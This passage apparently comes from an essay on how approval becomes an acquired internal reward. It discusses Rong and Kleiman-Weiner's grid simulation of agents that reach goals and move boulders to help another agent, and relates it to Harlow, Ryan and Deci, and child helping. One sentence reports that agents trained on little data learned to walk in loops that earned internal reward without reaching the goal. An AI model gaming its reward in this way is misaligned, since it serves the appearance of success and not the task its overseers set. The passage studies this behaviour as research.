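This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle on the grid, it also used the internal reward to learn to cope with five on its own, and did about as well as an agent that still received real approval. But when the network had been trained on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square.

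The same method worked for helping. In another version, the caregiver approved when a second agent reached its goal, and the learner had to move a boulder out of that agent's way. A learner with the internal model kept moving boulders after the caregiver left, while a learner without it stopped.

The reward in this model is clearly both internal and acquired. The model also suggests an answer to Harlow's objection that a secondary reward should fade once the primary one stops. The network learns only while the caregiver is present, so it doesn't learn in her absence that the green square has lost its value. However, the agent has to distinguish her absence from disapproval, or it would learn that reaching the square was no longer rewarded. The simulation doesn't show that toddlers who help without thanks learned to do so this way, but it makes that explanation more plausible, because it suggests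 that approval at home could have a lasting effect.

Whether the acquired reward is intrinsic depends on how one interprets Rᵢ, since the equation is the same either way. The agent resembles Ryan and Deci's introjected student, who works to keep up her pride, if Rᵢ stands for imagined approval, but it seeks the green square as an end if Rᵢ stands for the value the square now has for it. What the agent learns to value also depends on what the caregiver approves of. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if she approved when the boulder moved, and not when the other agent reached its goal, a simple learner would come to value moving boulders, whether or not that helped anyone.

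Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also assume that approval is rewarding by building it into the agent's total reward. Their simulation therefore explains how approval can give value to other things, but not why a child wants approval.
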